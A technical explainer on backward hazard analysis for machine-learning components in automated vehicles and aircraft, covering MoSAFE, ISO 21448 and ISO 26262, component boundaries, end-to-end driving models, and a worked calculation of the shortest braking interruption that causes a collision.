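# Backward hazard analysis for autonomous systems: deriving error limits for machine-learning components from unsafe system behaviour

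## What backward hazard analysis does

Backward hazard analysis is a way to set safety requirements for machine-learning (ML) components, the parts of a machine that acquire their behaviour from data. The analyst starts from a dangerous behaviour of the whole machine, such as a car failing to brake, and works back through its components to the errors that could produce it. The result is a limit on those errors that the ML component must meet. The name is a description rather than a term from any standard, and it covers a family of methods developed under other names. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) presents the most fully developed of these, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), which was designed for automated driving.

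The running example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A neural network, the object detector, processes each frame from a camera or laser scanner and outputs the distance to whatever is ahead. If it misses the stopped vehicle in one frame, the car may ease off the brakes for a fraction of a second, then brake a little harder to compensate, with no further effect. If it misses the vehicle in frame after frame, the lost braking adds up until even full braking cannot stop the car in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested this by feeding consecutive misses into real driving software in a simulator. Sequences of 23 misses caused no collision in 100 runs, while sequences of 27 caused one every time.

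An average accuracy figure hides this difference. A detector that finds the vehicle ahead in 95% of 10,000 frames misses it in 500. If the misses fall singly, at every twentieth frame, the car hardly loses any braking. If they come in ten unbroken runs of fifty, each on the final approach to a stopped vehicle, there may be ten crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that distance matters too, because a miss close to the car can be dangerous where a miss far down the road is harmless. The paper takes two sample claims from an earlier template for arguing that a vehicle is safe: that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The template has no step that connects the detection rate to the crash rate, so nobody can tell whether 87% is high enough.

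### From an error to an injury

An automated vehicle's sensors record its surroundings, and perception software turns the recordings into objects with positions and speeds. Planning software picks a path and a speed, often after another component has predicted what other road users will do, and the controls convert the plan into steering and braking. ML components do much of the perception. Other parts are conventional components, whose logic engineers wrote and can therefore model and inspect. In the braking example, these include a planner that follows fixed rules and the tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next and keeps following an obstacle through short gaps in detection.

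Czarnecki and Kuwajima follow the standard ISO 26262 in defining an error as a discrepancy between a value that a component computes or measures and the true or specified value. For perception, the true value is what is actually on the road. Prediction and planning have no such ground truth. Leaving out a likely future, such as another car turning, counts as a prediction error, and analysts judge a plan by how far it departs from the intended driving policy. An error sequence is the series of errors a component makes over time.

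In this analysis, a failure is a departure of the vehicle from its intended behaviour. Hazardous behaviour is vehicle behaviour that can lead to harm in some situation, and the standard example is an unintended lack of braking. The hazard is the potential source of harm, here the potential to hit something, and harm is the injury. These terms are kept separate because one does not always lead to the next. A lack of braking hurts nobody on an empty road. It becomes a hazardous event when there is a stopped vehicle ahead, but even then a human driver may step in or the vehicle ahead may pull away.

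ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), describes this chain but starts one step earlier, with a functional insufficiency. This can be a poor specification, such as a detection range too short for the roads the car will use, or poor performance, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. A triggering condition, such as bad weather or an unusual-looking vehicle, activates the insufficiency. The component then outputs an error that contributes to hazardous behaviour, which can cause harm if there is something to hit.

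Czarnecki and Kuwajima add time to this account. The standard describes an error causing a hazardous behaviour. They replace the error with a hazardous error pattern, which specifies a class of dangerous error sequences at one component, and the behaviour with a hazardous behaviour pattern, which specifies how large a deviation of the vehicle must be, how long it must last and when it must occur to be dangerous. They also sort the conditions of a scene by whether they affect the camera image, the chance of harm or both. The presence of a stopped vehicle affects both, its colour affects only the image, and road friction affects only the chance of harm. So an analyst can ignore colour when calculating how much lost braking causes a crash, but has to include it when estimating how often the detector misses the stopped vehicle.

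*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) distinguishes SOTIF from functional safety, the older field covered by ISO 26262. Functional safety deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, and SOTIF with functional insufficiencies and performance limits. A short circuit in the camera therefore falls under ISO 26262, while a detector that runs exactly as built, on sound hardware, but misses a pedestrian in fog falls under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. The two standards overlap a little in practice because both deal with insufficiencies of components, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima judge that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough.

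Even before machine learning, accidents happened in which no part failed. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Traditional Hazard Analysis* describes an aircraft that landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, one wheel first, and hydroplaned. The logic for the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft on the runway, required 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The reversers did not deploy, the pilots could not override the logic, and more reliable parts would not have helped.

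### What goes in and what comes out

The analyst needs a hazard, a situation in which it can arise, and a model of the system in that situation. The output is a requirement on the ML component, roughly in the form of a limit on the probability that the component misses the obstacle in at least m out of n frames in that situation.

1. Describe the situation and the intended behaviour, and check that the intended behaviour is itself safe.
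2. Find how far the vehicle can depart from that behaviour before harm follows.
3. Work back through the conventional components, one at a time, to the error patterns at the ML component's output that could cause such a departure.
4. Derive an upper limit on how often those patterns may occur from the accident rate that is acceptable for the whole vehicle.
5. Test the ML component against the limit, and test the models against the real system.

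The backward reasoning stops at the ML component. An engineer can read a tracker's rules and work out which inputs lead to a given output (the output's weakest precondition). This is typically infeasible for a neural network that takes in whole images, so the developers test the network to estimate how often the dangerous patterns occur.

ISO 21448 calls for developers to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A network may miss an object because of the scenery around it, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. If developers divide operation into kinds of road, object and weather, and measure the rate of dangerous patterns in each, they have a statistical case for safety without knowing the cause of any particular miss. The argument seems right as far as the requirement goes, provided the test data match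 the conditions of use. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge, however, that knowing the cause would help engineers repair the detector and would make the safety case stronger.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) also bases ML requirements on system hazards, and builds a whole development process on that principle. In one of its examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the network, this becomes a requirement that no bounding box (the rectangle a detector draws around an object) be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian. The example does not include a calculation that ties the 10% to a stopping distance. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as input from a separate safety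 process. Salay and colleagues called a very similar pedestrian example compelling but found in it no general approach for deriving component requirements from system requirements. Steps 2 to 4 of backward hazard analysis are an attempt to provide such an approach.

### Backward and forward

Much safety engineering works forward instead, from component failures to their effects on the system. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from 1949, the analyst lists the components, asks how each can fail, and traces the consequences up to the whole system. The MIT lecture applies it to a bridge crane. When defective bearings stop the hoist motor, the brake holds the hoist and the load can't move up or down. This is inconvenient, but it isn't an accident. Forward analysis produces many such entries, sometimes thousands of pages of them, because it treats important and unimportant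 failures alike. It also normally considers one failure at a time and requires the analyst to know the failure modes in advance.

This procedure works badly for an object detector. "Misses an object" is easy to list as a failure mode, but its effect depends on which frames the detector misses. One of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking manoeuvres spans 56 frames, which allows 2^56 different sequences of hits and misses, about 72 quadrillion and too many to simulate. An analyst working backward asks only which sequences could make the car lose too much braking, and may be able to describe all of them with a single condition on the number of misses.

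According to Leveson (1986), in *Building safe software*, working backward from hazards is worthwhile when failures differ in severity and only a relatively small number of them can lead to catastrophe. Driving seems to meet both conditions.

Backward analysis can start only from a hazard that someone has already thought of. According to NASA's guidance on fault trees for software, not all hazards in a complex system can be determined in advance, and the result depends on the analyst's judgement about which hazards to pursue and when to stop. The technique is also useless, according to the same guidance, if the starting point is as vague as "system fails". MoSAFE gets its starting points from a separate exercise in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour, so that "braking" yields no braking, too much braking and too little. This helps,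 but it cannot guarantee a complete list. ISO 21448 distinguishes hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they do not, and a backward analysis works on the known ones.

Analysts can also combine the backward and forward directions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima worked backward to derive a dangerous pattern, then injected missed detections into the driving software and ran it forward to see whether the predicted crashes occurred.

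### Where the method comes from

The reasoning comes from the theory of programming. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, used the term "weakest precondition" for the most general starting condition that guarantees a program will finish with the right result. If the instruction is "set m to x" and m must end up as the larger of x and y, the weakest precondition is that x is at least as large as y.

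Since the early 1960s, when Bell Labs analysed the Minuteman missile, safety engineers had worked backward from unwanted events using fault trees, diagrams that break an event down into combinations of causes. *Analyzing Software Safety* (Leveson and Harvey, 1983) applied the technique to software. By 1986 Leveson was describing it as Dijkstra's reasoning with a different target. The analyst assumes that the program has produced an unsafe output and works back through the code. If every path ends in a contradiction, the program cannot produce that output. This appeared to take much less work than proving a program correct, since the analyst can ignore outputs that are wrong but harmless. Leveson also saw that the technique could produce safety requirements for software. The analyst finds one by tracing a hazard down to the point where the software begins, for example to "computer fails to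 raise alarm" in a hospital monitoring system.

Early results on small programs were encouraging. NASA's guidance reports that the technique found a hazard that could have destroyed the Firewheel spacecraft, in about 1,200 lines of code that had already been extensively tested. Applying it to about 6,000 lines of shutdown software at a Canadian nuclear plant took three work months, compared with 30 work years for full functional verification. It found no errors, but the engineers added run-time checks as a result. NASA warns that the effort will probably not stay this low for larger programs.

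Clarke and McDermid (1993), in *Software fault trees and weakest preconditions*, formally defined the meaning of software fault trees in terms of weakest preconditions. They also criticised the templates that Leveson and her colleagues had drawn up to describe how individual program statements fail. They thought the templates had moved towards FMEA because they started from failures instead of working back from system hazards.

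All of this needs code that a person can trace backwards, and a trained neural network has no such code. Salay and colleagues avoided the problem by describing the network's errors from the outside. Their hazardous misperception pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that will cause hazardous behaviour in that situation. For a car waiting to turn left across traffic, the dangerous sequences are those in which the detector misses or misplaces an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the car sets off into its path. An analyst can build such a pattern from simple pieces, such as "a miss within 20 metres" in at least 30% of the frames of a drive.

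MoSAFE extends the idea from perception to the errors of any component, and adds a procedure for deriving the patterns from the vehicle's behaviour. It keeps Clarke and McDermid's fault tree, but each node is a pattern over time instead of a single fault. Czarnecki and Kuwajima have applied it to four kinds of hazardous behaviour in six driving scenarios. They checked one of the resulting models, for interrupted braking, against a real driving system in simulation.

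## Choosing the component boundary

A requirement on an ML component limits the errors in its output, so the analyst has to decide where the component begins and ends before deriving the requirement. In the braking example, the limit could apply to the detector's output for each frame, the tracker's output or the planned speed. Any of these limits would help prevent the same crash, but developers would need different tests for each.

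### Sensor and detector

MoSAFE treats the sensor and the detector as one block. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model this block as a probability distribution over distance estimates for a given scene, including the vehicle ahead, the scenery and any fog. For each frame, the block outputs the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, up to a maximum detection range. An output equal to the maximum means that the detector found nothing. If a vehicle is actually within range, that output is a miss, which can be identified by comparing it with the true distance.

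If the component includes both the camera and the network, random camera noise counts towards the component's error rate, and nobody has to define a correct image. But the error rate is measured for that camera and network together, so if the manufacturer fits a different camera, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the network is the same.

The alternative is to leave the camera outside the component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system, in which a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis so that the system can warn the crew. The ML component starts at the video signal, and the analysis assumes that the camera works normally and captures the scene faithfully. Random hardware failures go into the fault tree as a separate event. This division could miss a problem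 such as glare, because a camera dazzled by low sun has not broken down but does not capture the scene faithfully.

### Post-processing

In the aircraft system, simple logic collects the network's results for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detected one in at least six of them, in any order. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues analysed an earlier version of the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). According to Pai, they placed this logic in the braking controller, called it tracking, and implicitly treated the network alone as the ML component. Pai moves the logic into the ML component because it is closely coupled to sign detection.

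The error limit depends on where the component boundary is drawn. If the boundary is at the output of the confirmation logic, failures to confirm a sign must occur in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. If it is at the network's output, the network may miss the sign in at most one image in ten, according to a calculation that treats the images as independent. Testing the first limit directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a failure. Testing the second takes far less data, but meeting it protects the aircraft only if the misses do not cluster. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, and that developers must therefore test the finished component on realistic image sequences.

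MoSAFE leaves the tracker outside the ML component. The analyst can then work out from the tracker's rules how many missed detections it will bridge, and loosen the detector's limit accordingly. This boundary also suits the car industry's supply chains, since a supplier can test a detector against that limit without having the rest of the car.

A developer can set requirements at both interfaces, as Pai does. This seems sensible, because the outer interface connects to the hazard and the inner one gives the network's developers a target. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, where testing covers the whole AI system as well as its parts, including the model and its pre- and post-processing.

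### One component or several

A planner has several inputs and more than one can be wrong at once, which complicates the simplest approach of analysing one component at a time. The planner in MoSAFE uses the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's own speed to calculate how hard to brake. Missed detections interrupt the braking, and underestimating the speed makes it too weak. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate three cases: a dangerous pattern of misses with a tolerable speed error, an excessive speed error with a harmless number of misses, and both problems together. Because the two errors are independent and rare in their system, they leave out the combined case and add the probabilities of the first two. If each problem arose once in 10,000 approaches to a vehicle, the total would be about two in 10,000.

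That sum is a safe estimate even when the errors are related, because the chance of at least one of two errors is never more than the sum of their chances. But if the sensors are redundant, so that the car is in danger only when the camera and the laser scanner both miss an obstacle, the risk depends on how often they miss it together, which separate limits do not control. For such cases, Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend a single error pattern that covers both inputs.

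*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2023) describes a sign-recognition system with two dissimilar neural networks, designed to meet the certification requirements for aircraft functions of medium criticality. For this system, the analyst should draw the component boundary around both networks and set a limit on their joint failures.

### What every boundary assumes

Wherever the analyst draws the line, the resulting limit depends on five assumptions.

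1. The signal has a meaning that people can check against the truth. A distance in metres does. Even so, an accurate signal may leave out something important. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two scenes in which perception finds similar free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right lane, where the car may use the space. The other is a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons end, where children may step out. The free-space output is correct in both, so no limit on its errors would make the car slow down near the school.

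2. Errors reach the rest of the system only through the chosen interface. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. If perception wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something. The functional safety assessment had classed this function as not safety-relevant, because the driver is responsible for using it in the right place. A boundary drawn around obstacle detection would miss this route to a crash. Feedback can also defeat the assumption. Suppose that a planner intends to merge, and the prediction component, given that plan, forecasts that other drivers will make room. The forecast then makes the merge look safe. Ullrich and colleagues warn that checking modules one by one reaches its limits here, since every value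 passed between them may be permissible while the reasoning is circular.

3. The downstream parts behave as modelled. MoSAFE's model predicted that the driving software could tolerate 16 consecutive misses of a vehicle it had already detected: seven that the car could absorb and nine that the tracker would bridge. This was lower than the 23 that the software tolerated in simulation, mainly because the model assumed harder acceleration during the misses than actually occurred. That discrepancy was on the safe side. But if a software update cut the tracker's memory from nine frames to three, the model's prediction would fall from 16 to 10. The detector's old limit could then be too lax, although nobody had touched the network.

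4. The other inputs stay within tolerance. The braking that MoSAFE's planner requests depends on the square of the speed, so a 7% underestimate of the speed makes the braking about 14% too weak. The remedy is to choose a tolerance for the speed error and derive the limit on misses for the worst error within it. Timing matters as well. Pai assumes that images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. If the video froze, the network would give the same answer for every copy of the frozen image, and a single miss could fill all 12 places in the confirmation window.

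5. One cause does not corrupt several inputs at once. Suppose that the car brakes unless two detectors both miss an obstacle, and that each misses it for dangerously long in one approach in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would fail together in one approach in a million. If the detectors share a camera and most of their misses happen when the sun blinds it, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000.

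### Why the analysis stops at the network

MoSAFE's backward steps end at the detector's output because, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue, engineers cannot usually work back through a deep neural network as they can through a tracker's rules. A condition on the network's input would have to separate the camera images in which the network misses the vehicle from all other possible images, and a usable rule for this is unlikely to exist. To show that a shadow caused even a single miss, engineers would need a second image identical except for the shadow, and they may have no way to make one.

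Such a condition would also be of limited use. Engineers can improve the detector until its output meets the tracker's requirements, but they cannot control the images the detector receives from the road. A manufacturer can restrict where and when the car drives itself, but only in terms such as road type and weather, so MoSAFE describes the input in those terms rather than as pixels. Researchers have placed a similar boundary in TaxiNet, which steers a taxiing aircraft, between a network that estimates the aircraft's position and a conventional controller.

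### End-to-end driving models

Backward hazard analysis requires an interface that people can read. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes an end-to-end system as one in which a single learned module replaces the separate ones for perception, prediction and planning. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say such systems appeal partly because developers of separate perception modules may optimise detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Backward hazard analysis addresses much the same problem with a better requirement for the interface, whereas end-to-end training removes the interface or leaves its content to be learned.

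When learned modules do remain, they often exchange latent representations, long lists of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. If the perception part passes 256 such numbers to the planning part for every frame, the analyst would need to know which sequences of these lists make the car stop braking. But no engineer has defined the correct list for a road with a stopped vehicle on it, so the analyst has nothing to measure an error against. The planning part is also a network, so it has no rules to work back through. Developers can train a decoder to translate some of the numbers into, for example, object positions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that this translation is incomplete, so the planning part may be using information that the decoder does not reveal.

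This applies to some end-to-end systems more than others. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think their method still works for systems that combine neural networks with versions of classical algorithms adapted for joint training. Many recent designs also keep readable intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space. According to Guan and colleagues, these help with debugging, but a correct intermediate output does not guarantee a safe action. The map may show the stopped vehicle while the planner drives towards it, so a limit on map errors does not limit crashes.

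MoSAFE's analysis of the vehicle's behaviour applies whatever the software design, because the length of braking interruption that causes a crash does not depend on which software interrupted the braking. For a fully learned driver, the boundary moves out to the planned path or the control commands, and the limit applies to the dangerous driving behaviour itself. Testing is then much harder, because developers have to run the whole model in traffic that responds to it and look for events that occur at about the acceptable crash rate. They also have no tracker or rule-based planner whose compensating effect they can calculate.

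It is unclear how many cars this affects. In January 2026, Ullrich and colleagues still described the state of the art as predominantly modular, with AI increasingly used inside the modules. The market-research firm GII Research reports that segmented end-to-end systems, which join separate learned models, entered mass production in 2024 and 2025, and that companies are now introducing single-model systems. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut* reports that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng plans to deliver a single-model system globally in 2027, with Volkswagen as its launch partner in China.

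Internet Info Agency (2026) counted 3.129 million passenger cars sold in China from January to November 2025 with assisted navigation for city streets, 15.1% of the market, but this total includes systems of any design, so it does not show how common each design is. Guan and colleagues caution that their survey of published work may under-represent what companies do in private. It seems that the method still fits many current systems but fits the newest ones badly.

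### What to analyse instead

One option is to put a conventional checker between the learned driving model and the controls. The model proposes a path, and the checker rejects it if it leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit or comes too close to a collision. Engineers can model and inspect the checker, so they can again reason backward, at least as far as the proposed path. A dangerous path reaches the controls only if the model proposes it and the checker accepts it.

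Guan and colleagues call the placement of this "assurance boundary" the key research question. A checker that acts after planning may prevent collisions without improving the model's reasoning. Building the checks into training can improve the planner, but may make the checks harder to certify. Checks that are too lax add little protection, while overly strict ones make the car freeze in traffic. The checker also needs obstacle positions, and if it gets them from the same camera and network as the planner, it will accept a path through any obstacle the network missed.

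Developers can also measure how much input disturbance a model tolerates. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, did this for Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, each in its clean version and eight altered ones: four levels of random pixel noise, two densities of fog, one darker version and one brighter. For each type of driving situation, they found the highest noise level at which the average path error was less than 15% above its value on clean images. This limit is one part of a "safety envelope", the range of conditions in which the model performs acceptably.

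The noise limit across all clips was 50. In four of the six situations with enough clips to judge, the model stayed within the 15% margin even at 70, the highest level tested. Failures could still be severe where the noise limit was high. When a disturbance changed the written explanation, the planned path shifted about five times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted these cases into six bands by the size of the shift. At stop signs and signals, where the noise limit was 70, 11.8% of the cases fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping, where the limit was 50. By their account, traffic lights stand out clearly even in a noisy image, so the model rarely misreads them, but a misreading can turn a stop into a go. They therefore propose reporting both the noise limit and the share of severe failures for each situation.

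This is a forward analysis, and its link to harm is weak. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the 15% margin as reasonable but arbitrary, and their severity bands measure how far a path moved, not whether the car would have hit anything. They tested one model on one dataset. When they repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for stop signs and signals came out at 70 only 56% of the time. They also did not test temporal disturbances, such as dropped frames, so the results cannot show how long a disturbance must last to become dangerous. A developer could strengthen the approach by replacing the 15% margin with a deviation derived from the hazard, such as the loss of braking that makes a collision unavoidable.

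### Questions for a proposed boundary

An analyst can test a proposed boundary with a few questions before deriving a limit:

- Could a tester who knew exactly what was on the road mark each output as right or wrong?
- If every output at the interface were correct, could the component still contribute to the hazard, for example by allowing a feature to switch on in the wrong place?
- Does each foreseeable problem, including glare and a frozen video feed, clearly belong to one side of the boundary?
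- If engineers change the tracker or planner, will someone derive the limit again?
- Which backup parts share a camera, a network or a weakness in bad weather with the parts they are meant to back up?
- Can developers collect enough realistic data at this interface to find out whether the component meets the limit?

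## Specifying the hazardous behaviour

The hazardous behaviour "the car fails to brake" is too vague to reason back from. Before looking inside the system, the analyst has to turn it into a hazardous behaviour pattern, with figures for how much braking the car can lose, for how long and at what point in the approach.

### Finding the deviations

The guide words that MoSAFE applies to each intended behaviour come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s to examine its plants. A team takes an item, one of its properties and a guide word, and considers whether the combination could be dangerous. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve whose flow is "too much". Each guide word has a set meaning. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled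 Systems* (2022), "no" means the complete negation of what the designers intended, and "early" means that something happens before its intended time.

When a car should brake for a stationary vehicle ahead, interrupted or insufficient braking can make it hit that vehicle, and braking too hard can make another vehicle hit it from behind. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also analyse a car following another at a safe distance, and for that case they add unintended acceleration to the list of hazardous behaviours.

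Too much braking can cause collisions, a hazard that is easy to underrate because braking seems safe. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated this hazard in 258 automated vehicles made by Zoox. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the vehicles' hard braking contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. According to Zoox's recall notice, the software may have wrongly anticipated a collision. A requirement that limits only missed vehicles would not prevent such braking and could make it more common, because developers can reduce misses by letting the detector report vehicles on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms.

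The number of scenarios a team has to assess depends heavily on what it applies the guide words to. Teams following ISO 26262 usually list malfunctions inside the vehicle and combine each one with the situations the vehicle may meet. For an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, this produced 37 malfunctions, 108 scenes and more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering left 750 for people to assess. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the excess to duplication. Poor lane detection, a bad position estimate and a defective steering actuator can all make a car drift into oncoming traffic, and each gets its own entry.

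They start instead from what an observer outside the car could see. Either the car fails to accelerate, slow down or change course when it should, or it does one of these things when it should not. These six deviations cover all 37 malfunctions, as well as behaviour that no single malfunction would cause. However, the list no longer links each hazard to the parts of the system that could produce it, so engineers have to establish those links afterwards. This hardly matters for backward hazard analysis, because that is the purpose of its later steps.

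A generic list still needs adapting to the vehicle. The vehicles in Graubohm and colleagues' project can turn each wheel by up to 90 degrees, so unlike an ordinary car, they can change course suddenly without turning their bodies first. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, finds little guidance on adapting guide words to autonomous driving and advises developers to add their own where necessary.

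Guide words also give the kind of deviation but not its size. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, analysed delivery vans that follow paths sent by a depot's computers. Using "intermittent", one of their four guide words, they identified the hazard of a van hitting a pedestrian because its path updates arrive late. To handle lost or late updates, their design stops the van after three seconds without communication. They reason that a van at 15 mph covers 10 m in that time, which is the range of its sensors. They identified the right hazard but made a mistake in calculating the time limit, because 15 mph is 6.7 m/s and the van would cover about 20 m. By their reasoning, the limit should be about 1.5 seconds, and less once the braking distance is included.

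### Pairing deviations with situations

A lack of braking is harmless on an empty road, so the analyst has to list pairs of deviation and situation. In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), for example, the situation is a street where a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles.

The same deviation can also be far more serious in one situation than in another. Pandey and colleagues rated their depot's safety goals on the ISO 26262 scale, which runs from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A to D (the strictest). The rating depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avert the harm. The goal that the depot's sensors detect obstacles in a van's path was rated QM when vans moved at under 10 mph and people were kept out of their way. The rating rose to A at 10 to 25 mph, and to C when pedestrians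 were free to walk anywhere.

Graubohm and colleagues analysed a case where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, walks to the middle of the road and waits there for the car to pass. The car may hit the pedestrian if it accelerates, steers towards them or fails to slow down. If it brakes very sharply, it puts its own passengers at risk. Experts made these judgements by hand, and the researchers warn that experts can misjudge a hazard or leave one out.

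For braking, the analyst starts with the situation "there is a stationary vehicle ahead" and refines it to cover the full range of speeds, road friction, gradients and bends that the car will meet. Each combination needs its own calculation, though the equations often stay the same.

### Checking the intended behaviour

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 117.5 m from a stationary vehicle. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m short. Its brakes can deliver up to 8 m/s². At every moment the driving policy calculates the braking it needs from the speed v and the remaining distance d:

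required braking = v² / (2(d − 5))

At the start this is 225 / 225, or 1 m/s². If the car brakes at that rate, the value stays at 1 m/s² as its speed and remaining distance fall. The car stops after 15 seconds, having covered 112.5 m and used an eighth of its braking capacity, so the intended behaviour is safe.

Two more rules matter once something goes wrong. If the required braking is below 1 m/s², the car may accelerate back up to 15 m/s. If the required braking reaches 8 m/s², or the car is still moving within 5 m of the stationary vehicle, it brakes as hard as it can. A real policy would change its braking smoothly, but only the average level matters much here.

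The check is needed because a policy can be unsafe even with perfect inputs. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 14 m to stop, even at full braking. If the policy waited until the last 10 m to brake, the car would crash even with a perfect detector, so no limit on detection errors could prevent the crash.

### The shortest dangerous interruption

The next step is to add interruptions to this model. During an interruption the car behaves as if the road were clear, so it accelerates at 1 m/s² until it reaches 15 m/s. A run of missed detections could cause this.

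Suppose that the interruption starts when the car has slowed to speed v. Because it has been braking at 1 m/s², it is v²/2 + 5 metres from the stationary vehicle. Over the next τ seconds it travels vτ + τ²/2 metres and speeds up to v + τ. It then brakes at 8 m/s², which takes another (v + τ)²/16 metres. The car just touches the vehicle when the distance it needs equals the distance it has:

vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5

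Solving for τ gives

τ = (4/3)√(v² + 5) − v

This holds as long as the car does not get back to 15 m/s during the interruption, which is the case for starting speeds of up to about 11 m/s. At the start of the approach the car is already at 15 m/s and stays there, so the condition becomes 15τ + 14.06 = 117.5.

| Speed when the interruption starts | Distance to the stationary vehicle | Interruption that just causes contact |
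|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 117.5 m | 6.90 s |
| 10 m/s | 55.0 m | 3.66 s |
| 5 m/s | 17.5 m | 2.30 s |
| 2.54 m/s | 8.2 m | 1.97 s |
| 1 m/s | 5.5 m | 2.27 s |

The curve reaches its minimum where its slope is zero, at v = √(45/7), or about 2.54 m/s. At that speed, the car is 8.2 m from the stationary vehicle and 2.5 seconds from stopping. After 1.97 seconds of unwanted acceleration, it is moving at 4.5 m/s with 1.27 m left, exactly the distance it needs to brake to a stop.

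The timing of a braking loss therefore matters as much as its duration. Early in the approach, the car has enough room to lose nearly seven seconds of braking and still stop. In the last moments, it is moving so slowly that the 5 m gap gives it some protection. The worst point lies in between, when the car is moving at little more than walking pace.

The calculation so far covers one continuous interruption, but a real car might have several. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without proof, that a single interruption can always replace several and cause a harder impact. In one of their examples, the car has two interruptions, of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first, it has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1. The second leaves it too close to stop, and it hits the vehicle at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment causes an impact at the same speed. If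 the theorem holds, no set of interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds can cause a crash in this situation.

The shortest dangerous interruption, 1.97 seconds, depends on the assumed parameters. Changing them one at a time in the same equations shows roughly how much. The limit would rise to 2.96 seconds if the car coasted at constant speed during the interruption instead of accelerating. It would fall to 1.73 seconds on a slippery road that halved the maximum braking, to 1.25 seconds if the car were designed to stop 2 m short instead of 5 m, and to about 1.5 seconds if the car took an extra half second to react and kept accelerating meanwhile. The gap matters more than the brakes because the worst case happens at low speed, so a designer could make the car tolerate a weaker detector by leaving a larger gap.

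### From impact speed to injury

A crash at 1 m/s dents a bumper and a crash at 15 m/s may kill, so it makes sense to allow slow crashes more often than fast ones. ISO 26262 has four severity classes, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use crash statistics to assign a range of impact speeds to each class, then find the shortest interruption that could produce each speed.

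For impacts above about 5.2 m/s, the shortest interruption is one that is still going on when the car hits the vehicle. If the impact speed is V, the interruption began at speed V − τ, and setting the distance travelled equal to the distance available gives

τ = V − √(V²/2 − 5)

| Severity class | Impact speed | Shortest interruption, as published | Shortest interruption, from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
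| S0 | 0 to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s | 1.97 s |
| S1 | above 5.3 m/s | 2.29 s | 2.29 s |
| S2 | above 7.8 m/s | 2.76 s | 2.76 s |
| S3 | above 10.3 m/s | 3.57 s | 3.37 s |

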